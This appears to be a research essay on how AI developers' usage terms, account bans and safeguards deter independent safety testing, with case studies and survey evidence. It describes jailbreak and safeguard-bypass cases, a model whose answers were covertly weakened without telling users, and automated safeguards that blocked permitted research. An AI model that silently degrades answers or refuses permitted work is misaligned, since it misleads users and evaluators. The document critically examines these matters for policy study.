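Anthropic and OpenAI expect outsiders to get permission before they try to defeat a model's safeguards. *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) tested how well a similar approach worked for ordinary technology products. Two academics and two independent security researchers emailed 75 companies that made consumer software or devices such as printers, drones and smart toys, asking each for permission to look for vulnerabilities in one product and to get around its protections if necessary. If nobody answered, most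 of the researchers sent a letter to the company's lawyers.

More than half of the companies (39) never replied. Among the cases the study counted, the academics got permission in 13 of 33 and the independent researchers in 2 of 20, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.028). These counts exclude 16 companies that received only an email from the independent researchers and never answered. Including them lowers the independent researchers' success rate from 10% to about 6%.

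Fifteen companies agreed, but only two did so without conditions. Most wanted advance warning of any findings, four asked for editorial control over the published report, and two required a non-disclosure agreement. One approval took eight months. A company that refused wrote that it would not waive its rights under the DMCA.

Four researchers are too few to separate the effect of a university affiliation from that of a person's reputation. The method probably also reduced the number of approvals. The team avoided telephone calls to keep the requests uniform, and six companies that wanted a call stopped replying, whereas a real applicant would have agreed to one. AI developers with application forms and published criteria may also respond better than a printer manufacturer that receives an unexpected email.

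Two academics and one independent researcher agreed to take part in the study and then withdrew. Two of them feared retribution because they or their staff dealt regularly with manufacturers, which also privately funded some of their projects. Two cases are weak evidence, but AI safety researchers who rely on a developer for free API credits or early access are in much the same position.

### What security researchers report

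Surveys can reach people who never asked for permission. A volunteer group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, produced *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*. Gamero-Garrido and his co-authors ran a survey alongside their permission requests. The most recent survey, reported in *Under Pressure* by the journalists Doe and Whittaker (2026), collected responses in December 2025 and January 2026, more than three years after the US Department of Justice's 2022 charging policy.

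| | NTIA | Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | Doe and Whittaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 414 security researchers | 110 security researchers | 90 security researchers and 22 journalists |
| How they were found | Press, social media, personal networks | Emails to 1,369 people on security mailing lists | Social media and the journalists' own sites |
| Had received a legal threat | Not asked | 22% | 52% of the researchers |
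| Effect on their work | 60% named legal threats as a reason to hesitate over reporting a flaw | Over 38% had avoided a target because of legal concerns | 44% said fear of threats had affected their work |

The 60% figure comes from a question about what made people hesitate to report a vulnerability they had already found. Respondents could choose several reasons, and NTIA did not ask whether legal threats had kept them from looking for vulnerabilities. Most respondents (92%) generally coordinated their disclosures with the company or an intermediary, and only 4% typically kept their findings to themselves. The working group wrote that fear of legal action was not a barrier "per se", and it expected its sample to favour people with experience of disclosure.

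Gamero-Garrido's survey comes closest to measuring lost research. It listed legal concerns alongside other obstacles, such as a lack of data or computing equipment, so that respondents would not guess its purpose. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to strongly agree that legal concerns had kept them from studying a target as to strongly agree that the other obstacles had.

The answers are not entirely consistent, however. About half of the respondents said they had at some time feared legal action, and just over half of those had changed or abandoned a project because of it. That is roughly 26% of the whole sample, well below the 38% who said they had avoided a target. Much of the difference comes from people who said they had never feared legal action, a quarter of whom still agreed that legal concerns had put them off a target. Some of them may have answered carelessly. Others may routinely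 avoid legally doubtful targets without feeling afraid, as one would expect of people who follow norms or think they should keep to a contract.

Half of the respondents who had received a threat strongly agreed that legal concerns had made them avoid a target, compared with nearly a quarter of all respondents. This again suggests that personal threats have more influence than general rules. But only about two dozen respondents had received a threat, and the survey doesn't show whether they avoided the target before or after it. Just two respondents reported being sued.

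Only 8% of the people Gamero-Garrido and colleagues invited are in the final sample. Researchers with a grievance may have been more eager to answer, which would exaggerate the problem. But people whom legal trouble had driven out of the field before 2014 would not have been on the mailing lists, which would understate it.

The two surveys found their respondents in such different ways that Doe and Whittaker's results don't show that legal threats have more than doubled since 2017. Doe and Whittaker expected threatened people to be more willing to respond. Their 44% also includes journalists and fear of criminals, some of whom had sent death threats. Among respondents who had received a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change their work. Some who retracted had no lawyer or employer to support them, and in other cases an employer chose to retract to avoid risking a lawsuit.

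### Terms of service as a legal risk

Interviews give more detail on which laws researchers worry about. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about 130 projects and incidents, as well as eight professionals who support researchers in legal difficulty. The interviews totalled 54 hours and took place between November 2024 and January 2026, according to *Above the Parapets* (2026), a post by the disclose.io project.

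Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* that the researchers in their study mentioned contract law far more often than any other legal risk, including anti-hacking laws. The researchers explained that essential research often risks breaching the terms of service of the system under study. Some had abandoned projects or avoided whole areas of research. Others had found vulnerabilities and kept them secret, which leaves the flaws unrepaired and makes the researcher a target for theft and bribery. A stranger offered one researcher a large sum for a collection of undisclosed vulnerabilities and for staying silent, but the researcher did not sell. Some researchers carried on despite the risks, and several felt a duty to report what they had found.

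This study is the most direct evidence from outside AI that terms of service discourage testing, but it can't establish how often they do. Park's call for participants, *Research on legal risk experiences*, sought people who had at some point had to think seriously about legal risks, so researchers who had never thought about them had no reason to volunteer. Because the incidents span more than three decades, the study also can't isolate the effect of the 2022 charging policy.

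Some older incidents may make the present look worse than it is. Xiao and Sellars (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, write that the risks from anti-hacking law, copyright law and terms of service are now better understood and have in some respects improved considerably. But researchers interviewed by Pisaniello and colleagues doubted that the improvements would last, since many depend on informal decisions or non-binding guidance.

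Legal and ethical motives are also hard to separate. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, interviewed twenty security researchers. Many of the limits they set themselves coincided with the anti-hacking law, according to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*. They avoided unauthorized access and harm to other people's computers, partly to stay out of court and partly to protect third parties and their own reputations. If a researcher would never have read strangers' files anyway, the law against it has not restricted their work.

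### How far the results apply to AI testing

AI researchers know more about the terms they accept than most tenants do. They can read the legal literature, and many can consult a university lawyer, so the lease studies probably overstate how often AI researchers would mistake a doubtful clause for a valid one. But security researchers are also well informed, and a substantial minority of them still avoid targets. Legal advice doesn't always help, either. In the interviews by Park and Thomas, participants reported more bad experiences than good ones with institutional lawyers, and one warned that these lawyers protect the university rather than the researcher.

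Experts can also give AI researchers less certainty than they can give tenants. Massachusetts law clearly invalidates some lease clauses, so a tenant who learns this can be fairly sure that they don't bind her. An AI researcher who reads up on a testing restriction would still be unsure whether it binds her.

AI testers depend on the developer more than the people in most of these studies depended on the other party. A worker who joins a competitor has already left the employer that wrote the clause, so the employer needs a court to stop her. A security researcher who buys a printer can keep testing it even if the manufacturer objects. But a researcher who tests ChatGPT or Claude needs an account that the developer can close, so the same clause may well deter AI testers more than it would security researchers.

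The surveillance studies are the least useful for estimating the size of the effect, because someone who decides not to read about car bombs gives up a few minutes of reading, while a research team that drops a test may give up a publication and months of preparation. The studies are relevant only because AI developers can keep records of conversations. A tester who sends hundreds of prompts about self-harm knows that the developer may look at them, and some testers will be uncomfortable with that even if their contract allows the test.

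The security surveys are the best guide, but the 38% is the share of people who said that legal concerns had at least once kept them from studying a target, not the share of research lost. Someone who dropped one project out of fifty counts the same as someone who left the field, and another researcher may have studied the abandoned target instead. It seems reasonable to infer that restrictive terms affect a sizeable minority of AI testers at some point, but the surveys don't support an estimate of how many tests are not run as a result.

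### Whether clearer wording would be enough

Clearer wording could help with tests that a policy does not clearly allow or forbid, such as plain requests for self-harm methods, but not with the disguised requests that the policy plainly restricts. Clearer wording might even deter testers who had assumed nobody would mind.

Prescott and Starr's experiment gives further reason to doubt that clearer wording alone would be enough to stop a policy from deterring researchers. They told some workers that their clause had no legal force, but it still influenced the workers' decisions. A researcher who reads a clarified policy would have at least as many reasons to hold back, since the restriction would remain in force and the developer could still close her account.

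Participants told Park and Thomas that the temporary DMCA exemption for good-faith security research does not always fully allay their concerns. A developer's safe harbour could also leave researchers worried if the company can withdraw it or interpret it narrowly.

Removing a restriction seems more effective than explaining it. When Cowgill and his co-authors removed the non-compete from the contract, many more workers moved to a competitor. Comparing this study with Prescott and Starr's is rough, because Cowgill's team observed what freelancers did, whereas Prescott and Starr asked employees what they would do. An AI developer could run a better test by randomly offering some research accounts a clarified policy and others a full waiver, then comparing how many flaws each group reported.

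## How developers have enforced their terms against researchers

Researchers have only scattered cases from which to estimate the chance that a developer will act against them. The table lists the main ones up to December 2026. "Confirmed" means that a court filing documents the action, "admitted" means that the company or its staff acknowledged it, and "alleged" means that only the people affected or their colleagues have reported it. Some of the people affected were software developers or ordinary users, but researchers' accounts are subject to the same filters and appeals.

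| Date | Company | What it did | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| By March 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection, Midjourney | Suspended accounts used for public-interest research | Alleged |
| February 2024 | OpenAI | Accused The New York Times of hacking its products | Confirmed |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | Warned users who probed the o1 model's reasoning | Alleged |
| December 2024 | Microsoft | Sued people accused of using stolen logins to get past its AI safeguards | Confirmed |
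| February 2026 | Google | Restricted users who reached its models through outside tools | Admitted |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Weakened some answers without telling the user | Admitted |
| July 2026 | xAI | Sued a user over sexual images of children | Confirmed |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | Banned the security researcher known as log4j | Alleged |
| November 2026 | Google | Suspended a developer's entire Google account | Admitted as an error, which Google says had nothing to do with AI |

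In the newspaper's case, the filing confirms only that OpenAI made the accusation, not that the accusation was true.

### The suspensions behind the 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues wrote in March 2024 that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check what the researchers had asked the models, which rule each company applied or whether it later restored the accounts. Several of them do this kind of testing themselves, which makes the basic claim credible, but the number of suspensions is unclear.

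Longpre and colleagues describe only one case, that of Reid Southen. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus showed that Midjourney would produce near copies of frames from well-known films, which they called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or justification. According to Longpre and colleagues, suspensions without refunds quickly add up to hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it harder to open a new account. Those bans would also hinder people who misuse the service, so replacing an account may be harder than critics of usage policies tend to assume.

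Midjourney also added penalties to its terms, which Longpre and colleagues regard as an attempt to deter copyright research. It warned users whose knowing infringement costs the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Southen's test consisted of producing images that might infringe copyright, so he could hardly assume that the warning didn't apply to him, even though its literal target is people who infringe rather than people who document infringement. The licence for Meta's Llama 2 similarly ended a user's access if the model's outputs were used in intellectual property litigation.

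According to the same paper, many researchers start testing only after they see what happens to the first people who try, and then copy what those people did. If so, Southen's suspension may have discouraged more testers than the anonymous suspensions did, because other researchers could read about it.

### OpenAI's hacking allegation and the o1 warnings

In February 2024, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss parts of The New York Times' copyright suit. It claimed that the newspaper had paid someone to hack OpenAI's products with deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use, and that getting the models to reproduce articles had taken tens of thousands of attempts. The newspaper replied that it had merely used the products to look for evidence of copying.

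OpenAI's accusation included the persistence of the prompting, though the company did not seek damages over the prompts. Red-teamers also often need many attempts, so their records could be made to look just as suspicious.

The warnings came seven months later, after OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. ChatGPT showed users only a summary of the reasoning. People who tried to get the full version soon posted emails from OpenAI saying they had broken its rule against circumventing safeguards. OpenAI told them to stop and warned that they could lose access to the model after further violations. Some users suspected that merely mentioning the "reasoning trace" had triggered the warning.

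One recipient, Marco Figueroa, who managed bug bounty programmes for generative AI at Mozilla, complained that the warning got in the way of his red-teaming. OpenAI had given several reasons for hiding the model's reasoning, including user experience, competitive advantage and its ability to monitor that reasoning, so a rule about safeguards also protected a commercial secret. OpenAI has since written the restriction into its usage policies, in the 2026 ban on extracting "protected reasoning".

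### Claude Fable 5 and the hidden limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document that gives detailed safety information about a model. On page 13, Anthropic stated that it had decided to limit Fable's usefulness for "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Its examples were building systems for a model's first and largest stage of training, building infrastructure that spreads training across many machines, and designing AI chips. The statement caused an immediate outcry, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

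Anthropic also restricted Fable's answers on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and blocked attempts at distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). Users could see when those safeguards intervened. The new safeguards for model development "will not be visible to the user", according to the card, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) excerpted at length. Fable would still answer, but less well than it could.

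Anthropic named three methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors adjust the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning alters the model's behaviour by training a small set of numerical values instead of the whole model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimate that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

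The card presented the measures as a way to enforce Anthropic's terms, which already banned using Claude to develop competing models. According to the card, enforcing the ban through safeguards would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". Anthropic thus recognized that a written ban does little to stop the people the company most wants to stop. Critics say the same about bans on safety testing. The measures were aimed at rival developers rather than testers, but they could still have affected a safety researcher who, for instance, asked for help training a model from scratch to see how a flaw develops.

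The objections began within hours. As Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026), they came from open-source researchers who often criticize Anthropic and from safety experts who usually side with it:

- Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models for his work in an underhand way. He thought it showed Anthropic to be "anti-science".
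- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the measure "secret sabotage". He said it strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.
- Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.
- Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, mocked the idea of a model that helps with Alzheimer's research but becomes "a bit dumb" when the work involves AI.

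Some of these critics opposed the restriction itself, so disclosing it would not resolve their objection. Others worried mainly about the secrecy. *Understanding AI* reports concerns that the limits, and especially the secrecy, would hold back academic research.

Other well-known commentators did not join in. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, praised Fable's performance without focusing on the restrictions. Andrej Karpathy, who had announced the month before that he was joining Anthropic, welcomed the release but found the safeguards in general "a little too trigger-happy".

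By the next day Anthropic had reversed its decision to hide the safeguard. A spokesperson apologized and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's fuller explanation. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target an invisible one more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly while blocking few legitimate requests.

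Anthropic then announced that flagged requests would fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology. Users would see each time this happened, and API users would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) records in a changelog entry dated 11 June that the company changed both the safeguards and its description of them.

The restriction on frontier development stayed in place, and Anthropic warned that the safeguard might flag more harmless requests by mistake while the company refined the system. Researchers could now see when the safeguard had intervened, but some could have lost answers that the narrower, hidden version would have given them. Willison welcomed the change but thought it would have been much better to drop the whole category of refusals.

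Anthropic's argument for secrecy makes sense for security. A user who sees a refusal can reword the request until it gets through, but may not realize that a mediocre answer has been deliberately weakened. But secrecy would also mislead anyone testing what the model can do. The critics could object so quickly only because Anthropic had disclosed the measure. If a company weakened answers without disclosing it, outsiders would have to find the pattern themselves.

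### The ban on log4j

On 23 October 2026 OpenAI disabled the account of a security researcher who uses the name log4j. About two days earlier, log4j had posted a series about gaining full administrator control of their own Samsung television and claimed that the television sent data to Samsung and some 400 partners. The Vietnamese news site CafeF, in *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026), reports that OpenAI's email gave only "Cyber Abuse" as the reason, did not identify a request or conversation, and included a button for appeals.

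Log4j denied ever using OpenAI's models to find or exploit vulnerabilities and described the work as reverse engineering software on a personal machine. The ban reportedly cost log4j about $500. Log4j's post about the ban didn't mention the television, so the two may be unrelated. According to Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, OpenAI had not confirmed by 28 October which activity it had flagged.

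OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni later said on X that people should not lose their accounts simply for reverse-engineering devices, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*. He said that Codex, the company's coding tool, does not prohibit reverse engineering and that the blocks were largely accidental, the result of difficult decisions about where to draw safety boundaries. He added that OpenAI was fixing the problem.

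Gogineni's statement is the closest thing to an admission in this case, but it is an engineer's post about the restrictions in general, not a company ruling. IBTimes UK found no evidence that work on televisions had triggered them. If he is right, though, OpenAI's systems were blocking work that its rules allowed, and reading the policy more carefully would not have protected a researcher.

Other users told similar stories, which CafeF could not verify. One said OpenAI had rejected an appeal in less than an hour with a standard letter. Another said that, after several appeals, OpenAI had reopened the account within about 20 minutes. On 24 October a user asked OpenAI whether people with ordinary access may analyse a device's built-in software and take control of hardware they own, or need approval through Daybreak, its vetted security programme. CafeF found no public answer. It was unclear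 whether log4j had applied to that programme.

In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a user accepts that strong protections are necessary but asks that automated decisions identify the conversation or request that triggered them and the policy section involved, and include a brief explanation. As with rejected Daybreak applications, a full explanation could help an attacker, but naming the section would reveal little and would give an honest user a basis for appeal.

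Log4j blamed the ban on a crude automated classifier, bought three more computers and switched to running models at home. Log4j says this makes sense only for someone with $50,000 to $100,000 to spare. Matt Brown, a security consultant, also described restrictions on his work. He used GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor. Both men can apply their skills to other models fairly easily, but a researcher studying how ChatGPT itself behaves cannot switch to another model.

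### Google accounts and the fear of losing email

In February 2026, Google restricted users who had used OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to access Google's models through its coding tool, Antigravity. *Google bans Antigravity users over OpenClaw activity, cites surge in ‘malicious usage’* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that they had received no warning and that some said they had also lost access to Gmail. Varun Mohan, the Google engineer in charge of Antigravity, wrote that a surge of "malicious usage" had slowed the service for everyone else. He accepted that some users hadn't known they were breaking the terms.

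PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that on 27 February Google restored access for everyone it had restricted for using outside tools. Google kept the rule against such tools, named three forbidden ones and advised people to use an API key instead. The dispute was about how people connected to the model rather than what they asked it. But safety testers often send prompts with their own software, and the rule could have caught any who connected it through an Antigravity login.

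In *I got banned in AntiGravity*, Mauricio_Thales asked on Google's developer forum why he had been suspended. A reply quoted a clause under which using third-party software to access the service could be grounds for "suspension or termination of your account". The quoted clause did not specify whether that meant the Antigravity account or the entire Google account, which may hold years of email.

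At the end of November, a Google researcher asked on X why developers weren't switching from Anthropic's Opus to Gemini 4 Neon. Many replied that they might lose their Gmail accounts over a single violation in Gemini. TechRadar's *‘I'm not risking my Gmail account’* quotes a Reddit user who had already lost ChatGPT and Claude accounts and didn't care, because he could open new ones. He was unwilling to take the same risk with Google.

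In the best-known case, a developer called Noah lost his whole Google account because, according to Google, an automated system designed to detect hijacked accounts had misfired. Many people had blamed his use of Gemini or Antigravity. In a statement of 30 November, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?*, Google admitted that the suspension was a mistake but denied any connection with AI use.

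TechRadar nevertheless links the lost accounts to users' experiments with Google's AI tools. Only Google can see its records, so its explanation deserves some weight, but it also had a commercial reason to reassure customers.

Google added that it normally warns people who violate its AI policies and then disables only the AI service. This is quite different from what users described when they complained in February. Their cases may have been exceptions, or Google may have changed its practice since.

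On 1 December Google changed Antigravity's terms so that a violation would no longer affect the rest of a person's Google account, and promised ways to appeal or regain access. ASCII.jp's *Googleアカウント1回の違反で全停止の問題に進展？* (2026) notes that the change covers only Antigravity. The terms for the consumer version of Gemini still allow Google to suspend a user's other Google services after a serious violation. The university team with 500 prompts about self-harm would want to test that version, and its members would be wise not to use their personal accounts.

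These episodes mostly affected software developers, and there is no sign that Google was targeting safety researchers. But they show that an AI company can reduce the risks researchers face by changing a few lines of its terms. Google did so without permitting any additional testing.

### Whether a developer has sued a researcher

There is no well-known case, up to December 2026, of an AI developer suing a good-faith researcher for breaking its terms. An obscure one is possible. Arbitration is usually private, and a dispute that ends with a lawyer's letter leaves no court record. In 2025, Henderson and Lemley found that no developer had sought damages or a court order against a user, but companies have since become more willing to sue.

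In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people. Inc.'s *Microsoft Reveals New Cybersecurity Worry as Hackers Target Its AI Model* reports that they allegedly stole customers' login details and used special software to bypass the safeguards on Microsoft's AI services, including the image generator DALL-E. Microsoft accused them of violating the CFAA, the DMCA and racketeering laws, and a court allowed it to seize a website.

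The first two are the American laws that Longpre and colleagues want developers to promise not to use against researchers. Microsoft's complaint makes it more plausible that a company would use them against people who bypass an AI filter. But Microsoft's case involved stolen passwords, which give a company a much stronger claim than it would have against a researcher who tests through her own account.

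In July 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued a South Carolina man in federal court in Texas, accusing him of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material in breach of its terms. The company asked for damages and a permanent ban. Police had arrested the man earlier that year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the suit as apparently the first by an AI company against a user over what the company's own system produced. If that is correct, no developer had previously sued a researcher over a model's output.

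The allegations are unrelated to safety research, but xAI says the man designed prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards, which red-teamers also do. If a court ruled that this breached an enforceable contract, similar terms elsewhere would be harder to dismiss as empty threats. A court would still have good reason to treat a university study differently, particularly when deciding on damages.

xAI may also have had other motives for suing. As Stanciuc notes, people in several countries are suing xAI on the ground that the developer is responsible for what Grok makes. A lawsuit that blames the user supports its defence in those cases.

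Social media companies have acted against researchers more openly. New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political adverts Facebook showed them. In October 2020 Facebook told the project to stop, and in August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts. It cited its terms and a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American regulator. The FTC said publicly that the agreement did not prevent good-faith research. By then, Facebook had also cut the researchers off from data they were using in other studies.

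In July 2023 X Corp., which owns the social network formerly called Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech on the platform. X claimed the group had broken its terms by collecting posts automatically, and it sought millions of dollars for lost advertising. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the suit and found that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed.

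AI developers have less need for lawsuits like this one because closing a researcher's account usually ends the research, as it ended part of the NYU team's work.

### Missing counts and untold cases

There is no public count of researchers who have lost accounts. Companies sometimes publish the total number of accounts they suspend. xAI stated in its lawsuit that it had suspended 52,222 accounts during 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Is Suing a Grok User for Damages*, but it did not say how many belonged to people testing the system. OpenAI had published no figures on bans like log4j's when CafeF reported the case. Even a count of suspended researchers would not show how likely enforcement is, because nobody knows how many people run forbidden tests without consequences.

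Very few appeals become public, and most of those are known only from unverified posts by the people who made them. It is therefore impossible to tell whether companies quickly correct most mistakes or leave most of them in place. Users can compare experiences when a fault affects many of them at once, as in the August lockout from OpenAI's vetted programme, but a single researcher whose appeal is rejected has no similar cases to compare it with.

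The known cases are also a skewed sample. Southen, Figueroa and log4j were willing to complain in public and had an audience. Someone who hopes to get her account back, or who relies on the same company for research credits, has good reason to keep quiet. For biology researchers whom Anthropic banned, a full explanation might also reveal dangerous details. This suggests that some cases have not become public.

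Other factors could make enforcement look harsher than it is. People rarely post about accounts that a company quickly restores, and news outlets have little reason to cover researchers who test models without trouble. Someone banned for real misuse may also claim to be a researcher, and the company may be unable to dispute this without revealing that person's conversations.

Developers could settle much of this by publishing how many accounts they suspend under each clause, how many of those users appeal and how many get their accounts back. Users who appeal could state whether they were doing research. Some would lie, but the figures would still show how often a company reverses its suspensions, without revealing how it detects misuse.

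## What happens to safety testing

Under a restrictive policy, the university team with 500 prompts about self-harm might drop the study, ask about something milder, keep its worst results private, or test a model it can download instead. If it carries out the study as planned, a safeguard might alter some of the answers and cause the team to publish a wrong figure.

Longpre et al. give the fullest account of such losses. They base it on informal discussions with colleagues and don't state how many people reported each problem. They also warn that it leaves out people who decided against safety research, couldn't get access to the systems, or feared legal liability. The account can therefore show how testing might suffer, but not how often it does.

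### Tests that nobody runs

According to Longpre and colleagues, uncertainty about account suspensions may delay important research or narrow its scope. Applying for access doesn't always help, because researchers without connections to a company may never hear back.

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of prompts for red-teaming. One, a doctoral student in the United States, said OpenAI had banned the student's laboratory from its API for violating the usage terms. The laboratory's study required generating and evaluating harmful content. The interviewers discuss the ban as a problem with using one language model to judge another's answers. If the laboratory used OpenAI's model as a judge, the ban could also have disrupted its tests of other companies' models.

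One ban among 22 people is weak evidence of how common bans are. The interviewers found candidates through published datasets and papers, and first invited those with the most downloads, citations and similar signs of influence. A researcher who gave up before publishing anything could not have been selected. *Organization Matters* (2025), another interview study, also sampled people who were already red-teaming.

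In a better-documented case, the obstacle was data retention. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations of Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to expose its private questions. ARC's tests don't measure safety, but an evaluator with confidential questions about pathogens could have the same objection, even with a waiver of the ban on jailbreaking.

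### Milder questions in place of serious ones

Researchers may also keep testing but choose safer subjects. Longpre and colleagues describe an incentive to study fairly harmless prompts rather than offensive or dangerous ones, and text rather than more provocative images. They attribute this to fear of how companies or the research community might react, so a promise from the developer would remove only part of the incentive.

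A shift like this is hard to detect because it may not reduce the number of papers. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) put 17 prompts about each of 400 books to six models, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models refused only 30 of the 40,800 requests. This result is useful evidence about censorship, but it doesn't show whether the same models would help someone make a poison. It would be unfair to assume the researchers chose books because they were afraid to ask about poisons.

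Habit and convenience may narrow safety testing as much as usage terms do. In interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, some participants said they took their categories of harm from whatever dataset they reused, and others followed earlier papers so that they could compare results fairly. One gave illegal activities priority over fake news about celebrities because he considered them more serious, the opposite of what Longpre and his co-authors feared. Nineteen of the 22 participants tested single prompts rather than whole conversations, although a model that refuses a direct request for bomb instructions may give them after several turns.

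### Findings withheld or delayed

Longpre and colleagues report that researchers who lack clear guidance on publishing may share sensitive results only with a few personal contacts. Other laboratories then can't repeat the work, and the public learns about a flaw late or not at all. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) adds that developers have targeted AI researchers over their work and that some researchers were told to redact parts of it.

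Legal risk can also lead evaluators invited by a developer to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions, which is partly why *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends considering a legal safe harbour in their contracts. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), developers have reportedly limited evaluators' access to details of their models and demanded very fast results. Such deadlines may leave evaluators too little time to be sure of their findings.

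Researchers also have good reasons to withhold some material. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards hold up over long conversations, reports that some jailbreaks worked but omits the exact prompts because they could help attackers. It also withholds the descriptions of two test objectives, but offers summaries to verified safety researchers. Counting all redacted papers as evidence of a chilling effect would wrongly include this one. Cases where researchers hide the failure itself are more worrying, and they rarely leave a public trace.

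### Work that moves to open-weight models

Longpre and colleagues say that researchers have scientific reasons to prefer a downloadable model such as Llama, besides keeping their accounts safe. Thorough testing often requires the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, a copy of the model from before its safety training, and a version that doesn't change. Companies rarely provide these for their commercial models. With a commercial chatbot, it can also be hard to tell whether a filter blocked the question, the model declined to answer, or the interface cut the answer off.

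*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) examines how closed models threaten the validity of research. Outsiders know very little about how companies train these models, and the models keep changing. ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review system for language research, advises reviewers not to ask authors for comparisons with closed models. A team might therefore choose Llama without thinking about the terms of service.

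*TukaBench* (2026) tests jailbreaks in African languages. The provider of Grok-3 and Grok-4 retired both models during the project, so the paper reports only the results obtained for them before then. This is less of a risk for the study's six open-weight models, since anyone who has a copy of one can keep using it.

A paper that tests only open-weight models isn't necessarily evidence of deterrence. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large safety audit, lists its restriction to such models as a limitation, but usage terms are only one possible explanation. The security consultant Matt Brown is a clearer case. IBTimes UK reports that he blamed overcautious safeguards for his growing use of other models. However, he was examining devices, not testing the AI itself.

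When researchers move their testing to open-weight models, the public loses information about the products most people use. A study of Llama can't show whether ChatGPT's filters catch a disguised request for self-harm methods. But another team can repeat the Llama study years later on exactly the same model, so some of these moves may improve the research.

### Scores from a weakened or mixed model

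A hidden limitation can spoil a test that the researcher ran correctly. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 tasks, but a hidden safeguard weakens its answers on 20 of the 100, so that it solves 6 of those instead of 16. The tester records a score of 70 and can't distinguish this model from one that can solve only 70.

The error is *f* × (*c* − *w*), where *f* is the share of tasks affected, *c* is the model's success rate on those tasks at full strength, and *w* is its success rate when weakened. In the example, this is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.3), or 10 percentage points. The tester knows none of the three values. Running more tasks of the same kind doesn't correct the error, because that reduces only random error, and the safeguard consistently lowers the score. If the test measures a dangerous ability, the model will look safer than it would be if someone got around the safeguard.

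Anthropic expected its hidden limit on Fable 5 to affect only a tiny share of traffic, but that share is a poor measure of the effect on research. A test of how well the model helps build other advanced models might consist almost entirely of affected requests. Still, the damage was probably small, since the limit lasted only about two days and, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out, did not target AI research in general.

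Fable's visible safeguards give a better idea of how large such distortions can be. Vals AI, a company that tests models, found that Fable refused many prompts and let the older model Opus 4.8 handle those. It then published a second set of scores that counted the refusals as failures. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) made a similar comparison for the next version, with Opus 5 as an additional fallback. The table shows some of the results, including two reported in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

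| Model and test | Fallback answers included | Flagged tasks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, overall Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
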